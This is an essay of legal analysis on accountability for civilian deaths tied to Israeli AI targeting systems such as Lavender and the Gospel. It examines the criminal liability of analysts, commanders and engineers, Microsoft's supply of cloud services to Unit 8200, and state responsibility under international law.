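The rule that protects analysts is much older than Lavender. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime. Neither does a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller used both examples in a 2023 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal* to answer critics of autonomous weapons. He argued that an accountability gap matters only if it is larger than the gap when states use only human soldiers. He also expected machines to misidentify targets less often than people, which would leave fewer unpunished mistakes.

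Bo replied in the same journal in 2025. She accepts that the gap exists and that courts have tried few cases about the conduct of hostilities, but she refuses to treat it as inevitable. She attributes it partly to a lack of political will to deal with unintended harm and a readiness to call systemic failures "mistakes". She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone in a targeting process can blame somebody else, as when the person preparing the strike blames pressure from the commander and the commander blames the intelligence.

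Her other objection is that nobody can cleanly compare human and machine error. Militaries publish few statistics on how often people misidentify targets, and a machine's error rate on one sample may not hold in new circumstances. The two kinds of error are also hard to separate. People choose the training data and the labels, the software produces a name, and a person who has come to expect good names approves it. If Lavender marked a policeman because its training data included Internal Security Ministry employees, the mistake began with a person's choice of data.

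Heller is right that criminal law would treat a mistaken analyst the same way whether the analyst used a paper file or Lavender. His comparison works less well for the number of mistakes, because software can increase the number of attacks. If analysts working by hand misidentify 20 per cent of 1,000 targets, they make 200 errors. If software misidentifies 10 per cent of 37,000, it has half the error rate but makes 3,700 errors. The accountability gap is the same for each mistake, but it affects far more people.

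### From single errors to policy

Another approach is to examine the decisions that applied to every wrong name instead of looking for the person responsible for each one. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that the laws of war apply to attacks one at a time, which reveals almost nothing about the overall result when an army produces targets by the thousand. In his view, a human signature on each strike made mass bombardment look like many separate, legally defensible decisions.

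According to the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When Halevi said the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings. If the account is accurate, it is evidence of pressure from the prime minister, but not of an order to attack any particular civilian.

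Ben Daniel's claim that the killing could not have happened on this scale without AI goes beyond the evidence on the software. The bombing of high-rises and other "power targets" reportedly followed a strategy older than either program. He also calls the war a genocide, a charge that Israel rejects and that requires proof of intent to destroy a group. His point about policy does not depend on either claim.

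People chose the threshold score, allowed officers to adopt the lists without reading the intelligence, and set the number of civilian deaths permitted. An interviewee in the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* called setting such limits from an office "the ultimate abdication of responsibility". Legally, however, a written limit can help establish responsibility, because it can identify who set it and what that person expected to happen.

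A superior who approved the lists after learning of the 10 per cent error rate could not claim to have believed that every man on them was a militant. The honest-mistake defence is therefore much weaker for the superior than for an analyst assessing a single name. The prosecutor would not need Article 28, because a person who orders a war crime is liable for the order itself. But knowing that some civilians will die by mistake is different from directing attacks against civilians, and every army tolerates some misidentification. The prosecutor would have stronger evidence of intent if the superior knew errors were common and cancelled a proper check despite having the time and staff for it. International judges have sometimes inferred an intention to attack civilians when attackers made little effort to distinguish them from fighters.

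The limits on civilian deaths also raise the question of a separate crime, that of launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm. The number set as the limit is evidence of what the superior expected. Scharf and Bazzy quote Sarah Harrison, a former US Defense Department lawyer, who said that 15 civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate but that no fixed number could be lawful for a whole category of targets. The Rome Statute includes this crime only for international armed conflicts, so a prosecutor would also have to show that the strike was part of one.

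Lawfare made a similar argument after a US strike on an Iranian elementary school killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls. Some people had speculated that Anthropic's AI might be partly to blame, but Lawfare argued that the real problem was the Defense Department's deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it.

Focusing on policy rather than individual errors narrows the accountability gap but does not close it. If officers lowered the threshold under pressure from above, it may be impossible to say who set it on a given day. The IDF also disputes that there were preset limits on civilian deaths, and the orders that could settle the matter remain secret. Even if a senior officer were successfully prosecuted, no one might be convicted for the death of a particular man whom an analyst honestly mistook for a militant.

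### The Biari strike

In one case the identification was correct. In late 2023 Israel was looking for Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander who it believed had helped plan the 7 October attacks. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that the military used an experimental AI tool to analyse the audio of his calls and estimate where he was. Officers approved a strike on the area even though some in the military warned that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and, reportedly, more than 125 civilians.

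The legal issue in the Biari strike is proportionality, because he was correctly identified and a better identity check would not have saved anyone. The software bears on proportionality because an approximate location can require destroying a larger area, which raises the number of civilians the commander should expect to kill. Scharf and Bazzy call the civilian harm foreseeably disproportionate and say that the commanders' reliance on the AI complicates accountability. In one respect, accountability seems simpler here than with Lavender's lists, because officers approved a single strike on a known man after hearing a warning.

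Even with the warning, a prosecutor would have to prove that the civilian deaths the attacking commander expected, rather than the final toll, were clearly excessive compared with the military advantage of killing Biari. There is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. A senior commander's death could justify more civilian harm than a junior militant's, so it might be easier to prove what the officers knew about the Biari strike than to prove that the harm was clearly excessive. The excess would be easier to show for a strike on a junior militant at home with his family, but the prosecutor would first need to find out who approved the strike and what they expected it to do.

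## What developers, companies and states answer for

When a product kills someone, lawyers usually look to its manufacturer, and the older debate about autonomous weapons was partly about whether victims could sue the manufacturer. According to press reports, Lavender and the Gospel have no outside manufacturer because Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, built them itself. This means the developers were largely members of the armed forces, and in international law their work was an act of the state.

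The boundary between the army and industry is not entirely clear. Scharf and Bazzy write that Unit 8200 develops AI with universities and private firms. Avi Hasson, head of the Israeli non-profit Startup Nation Central, has said that reservists from Meta, Google and Microsoft brought the military "know-how and access to key technologies". An engineer who writes targeting code on reserve duty does so as a soldier. His civilian employer does not answer for that code, though it may answer for services it sells to his unit.

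### What an engineer could be guilty of

*Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer, Verfassungsblog, 2024) argues that duties under the law of war begin at the programming stage. Developers must choose training data that will not lead to false positives, build in safeguards that reflect the law, and provide for enough human review to catch errors. Wiese and Langer give the example of civil defence workers who were labelled as Hamas operatives in Lavender's training data, which would have trained the program to look for characteristics that civilians share.

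Convicting someone over a bad label is hard. Suppose a policeman would have scored 60, but mislabelled ministry employees in the training data raise his score to 75. He is safe while the threshold is 80. On a slow day an officer lowers it to 70, an analyst approves the name, and a bomb kills him. He would have lived if the labels had been correct or if the threshold had stayed at 80. The labelling and the lower threshold both caused his death, and a court can hold several people responsible for the same death.

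Any of this would be hard to prove, because a prosecutor would need the training data, the version of the model in use that day and the threshold, all of which are secret. Scharf and Bazzy warn that if the software has changed since, experts may be unable to reconstruct how it worked at the time.

Most of the people who build a large program understand only part of it. Scharf and Bazzy describe a "problem of many hands", in which nobody has contributed enough to take the blame. The engineer who wrote the code that sorted phone records may never have seen the labels, and whoever chose the labels may not have known that officers would stop reading the intelligence.

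An engineer's responsibility depends partly on what he knew and what he did with that knowledge. He is further from the strike than the analyst and has usually never heard of the man who dies, but he may know more than the analyst about how often the program is wrong. Sparrow thought programmers who disclosed a weapon's limits were not to blame for its mistakes. If Abraham's sources are right, the army knew of the 10 per cent error rate when it approved Lavender's lists, so most of the blame falls on the people who approved them. An engineer who had hidden the rate would be much more to blame.

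### Katanga and the "digital co-perpetrator"

Scharf and Bazzy try to get around these obstacles by treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator", an idea they offer alongside "digital subordinates". The program would never stand trial, but the people who knowingly contributed to it, including programmers and procurement officers, would be accessories to the crimes it helped bring about.

Scharf and Bazzy model their argument on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro in 2003. The ICC first charged him as a principal, but in 2014 it convicted him as an accessory under Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, which covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by "a group of persons acting with a common purpose". Scharf and Bazzy argue that targeting software, like Katanga, can make an unlawful attack possible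 without carrying it out. They read the judgment as punishing conscious participation in a system of violence with foreseeable results.

Article 25(3)(d) is narrower than that. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or purpose, or know that the group intends to commit the crime. At Bogoro the attackers had set out to kill Hema civilians as well as the soldiers based there. The judges found that attackers had also raped and enslaved women. Katanga had helped make the attack possible, but the judges acquitted him of those crimes because the evidence did not show that the common purpose included them.

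Lavender's engineers would therefore be accessories only if a group of officers meant to commit a crime and the engineers knew it. Knowing that the system's error rate makes it dangerous is not the same as knowing that officers intend to attack civilians. Calling the software a co-perpetrator does not establish a shared criminal purpose, because the provision requires a group of persons. If the analysts and commanders all made honest mistakes, they committed no crime that an engineer could have assisted.

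Scharf and Bazzy would accept a weaker mental element, *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a risk of harm and going ahead anyway. ICC judges refused to read that standard into Article 30 in the cases of Jean-Pierre Bemba and Thomas Lubanga. Scharf and Bazzy also want to reach contributors who "should have known", but those words come from the Statute's provision on commanders, not Article 25(3)(d). One of the proposal's main attractions is that developers would no longer benefit from staying ignorant about their own systems, but ignorance still protects them while the test is actual knowledge.

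The existing provision could cover some cases without any new doctrine. Suppose officers knew that civil defence workers were civilians and meant to bomb them anyway. An engineer who learned of this and kept tuning the software to find such workers could be guilty.

A more radical proposal would drop the mental element. *A Taste of Armageddon*, a 2025 article by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake that Scharf and Bazzy discuss, argues that taking part in a collective system such as AI-assisted military infrastructure should be enough for guilt. It relies on joint criminal enterprise III, a doctrine the Yugoslavia tribunal set out in 1999 in the case of Duško Tadić. The doctrine makes people who join a criminal plan also answer for further crimes that were a foreseeable consequence of the plan.

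Scharf and Bazzy object that this is not strict liability, because the further crime must still be foreseeable. Critics also call the doctrine "guilt by association", the ICC has never applied it, and the tribunal for the Khmer Rouge's crimes in Cambodia held that customary law did not recognise it in 1975. Strict liability would require states to amend the Rome Statute, which Scharf and Bazzy think unlikely in the present political climate. Under strict liability, courts would also convict an engineer who warned about the error rate along with one who hid it. Strict liability is easier to defend in claims for compensation, because nobody goes to prison.

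### Microsoft and the other suppliers

More is known about Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200 than about any other supplier's. In May 2025, three months after an Associated Press investigation, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its AI or its cloud platform, Azure, to target or harm people in Gaza. But Microsoft could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did in a government cloud that other companies supplied, so its statement did not cover those uses.

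On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted phone calls on Azure. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that officers could replay and analyse the content of millions of Palestinian calls a day. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the first results on 25 September in a message to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

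Smith wrote that Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions held by the Israeli defence ministry, including "specific cloud storage and AI services and technologies". He did not specify the AI services or name the unit involved, which Davies and Abraham identify as Unit 8200. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith said Microsoft acted because it does not allow customers to use its technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. He made no finding about targeting.

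Microsoft's published findings do not mention Lavender or the Gospel, and the company says it never created or provided the specialised software that militaries typically use for surveillance and operations. Press reports suggest an indirect connection to targeting. Intelligence from the calls reportedly helped the military plan bombing campaigns, according to Arab News' *Microsoft terminates Israel’s access to technology it used for mass surveillance*. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military could cross-check intelligence processed on Azure with its own targeting systems. If so, Azure may have held some of the information behind a recommendation even if the program that made it ran elsewhere.

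The inquiry could not have settled this. Covington's investigators read Microsoft's emails and financial records but did not examine the ministry's data, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The Decoder lists the unexamined data among the questions the inquiry left unanswered.

Cutting off the services probably had little effect on the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian story republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI services, including translation.

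Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the inquiry in June 2026, left the findings unchanged. Microsoft promised to review national security contracts more closely before signing them and to give clearer guidance to employees who hold foreign security clearances. The guidance addresses a real weakness. Davies and Abraham report that several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists, and that the inquiry examined their conflicting loyalties. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, attributes Microsoft's initial all-clear partly to how little the best-informed people disclosed.

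Making Microsoft liable for a strike would take much more than this. The ICC can try only individuals, so a prosecutor would have to charge executives. Ordinary aiding and abetting under the Rome Statute requires acting for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a company that sells storage usually does so only to make money. Under Article 25(3)(d), knowledge of the group's intention could be enough, but executives who never see their customers' data can plausibly say they didn't know of it.

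Some legal groups are trying to make it harder for companies to claim ignorance. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced that a coalition had sent Microsoft and its executives a second warning on 7 December 2026. The groups believe that the company is probably contributing substantially to Israeli violations of international law. A future claimant could cite the warning, which is not itself a lawsuit, to show what the executives had been told.

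Privacy law is an easier route because a complainant does not need to prove a war crime. IHRB says Microsoft was alarmed by its exposure under EU law, which arose because the servers were in Europe. Two advocacy groups have filed a privacy complaint in the Netherlands, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). The groups say whistleblower evidence links data at Microsoft's Dutch facility to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use. Even if they win, the case will not determine who is responsible for a bombing.

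Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, named Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Palantir in a 2025 report on companies that she accuses of profiting from Israel's occupation and the war. Special rapporteurs are independent experts whose findings do not bind courts. A company's sale of technology to the Israeli military is not evidence that it supplied Lavender or the Gospel.

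### Why the state remains responsible

A state is responsible under international law for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules of state responsibility in 2001.

Attributing the use of Lavender and the Gospel to Israel is simple, because armed forces are an organ of the state. What their members do in that capacity counts as the state's act, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. This covers the military engineer who labels the data, the officer who lowers the threshold for marking someone as a target, and the analyst who listens for a man's voice to check the target's sex. A private contractor's acts count as the state's only in special cases, such as when the state has given it governmental powers or directs what it does. Selling cloud storage to an army would not normally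 make a company's acts the state's.

The next step is to show a breach, such as a failure to do everything feasible to verify a target. A claimant would have to show that the army bombed a man on an unchecked recommendation when a proper check was possible, but would not need to name the analyst or prove what he was thinking. The division of blame between engineers, analysts and commanders would not matter either, since they all acted for the same state. This largely removes the problem of many hands, which causes such difficulty in criminal trials.

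Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, concludes that military AI poses no unique problem for state responsibility. She imagines an army base whose defence system mistakes fleeing villagers with machetes for attackers. If the system fires by itself, she argues, the commander broke the law by deploying it without a way to verify targets, and his state is responsible. Wiese and Langer reach the same conclusion about Lavender, because people decided how to build and use it. If those people gave up control over it, that decision may itself have been a violation.

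In another version of Pacholska's example, the commander asks sentries to look at the villagers, and he gives the order to fire after they confirm that the group seems hostile. Pacholska argues that if he could not feasibly have done more, his honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach, so the state is not responsible for the deaths. She points to the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which looked for evidence that Eritrea intended to target civilians, and to Israel's position that a commander's intent is critical. Other scholars think that an attack on civilians violates the rule of distinction whatever the attacker believed.

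If Pacholska is right, the accountability gap extends to states, as it already did when armies used only human sentries. The gap would cover a strike on a man whom Lavender wrongly marked if analysts had investigated him properly. It would not cover a strike that an officer approved after 20 seconds, because the officer checked only whether the target was male, whereas the sentries in her example checked whether the villagers were hostile.

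A state might also describe a wrong recommendation as a malfunction. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, warns that governments can blame algorithmic "errors" for civilian deaths. This excuse has some legal basis, since harm from a technical fault has traditionally not counted as a breach. Pacholska cites the war in Yemen, where UN experts were concerned at how often the Saudi-led coalition's investigators blamed "technical error" without any apparent change in the coalition's procedures. The excuse would be weak for Lavender, because the army measured the error rate before it approved the lists. The errors were a known limitation of the software, and the army had to allow for them.

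### Finding a court

A state that violates the law of war owes compensation, but armies often pay victims without admitting responsibility. The United States did so after it bombed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. These payments help families but do not establish whether the attack was lawful.

A claimant needs evidence and a court to get a ruling. The Israeli military holds the evidence on Lavender. Wiese and Langer call transparency about training data and intelligence processes essential, but they do not identify anyone who could compel it. Courts in other countries mostly cannot hear such claims, because the International Court of Justice held in 2012 that states are immune from foreign lawsuits over what their armed forces do in war. The Eritrea-Ethiopia commission could rule on violations only because both governments agreed to create it.

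The ICJ can hear a case against a state only with that state's consent, and Israel withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 1985. South Africa's case against Israel, filed in December 2023, relies on the Genocide Convention, which both countries have joined. The court can therefore rule on genocide and related duties, but not on whether a 20-second check breached the duty to verify a target. Evidence about the software could still help show whether there was genocidal intent.

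ICC judges issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant. Their public summary concentrated on starvation and the denial of aid, and did not mention targeting software. They said the prosecution's material supported findings on only two incidents of attacks against civilians. The warrants are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether software played a part in either incident.

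In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court set a standard that fits these systems well. Its judgment on targeted killings required the army to have well-founded information about a target's identity, to investigate independently after a strike and, in appropriate cases, to compensate innocent civilians. A family in Gaza would struggle to claim damages under that judgment, because Israeli law bars residents of territory the government has declared hostile from suing the state for compensation. In 2022, the same court upheld the bar against a Palestinian whom Israeli soldiers had shot in Gaza when he was a teenager.
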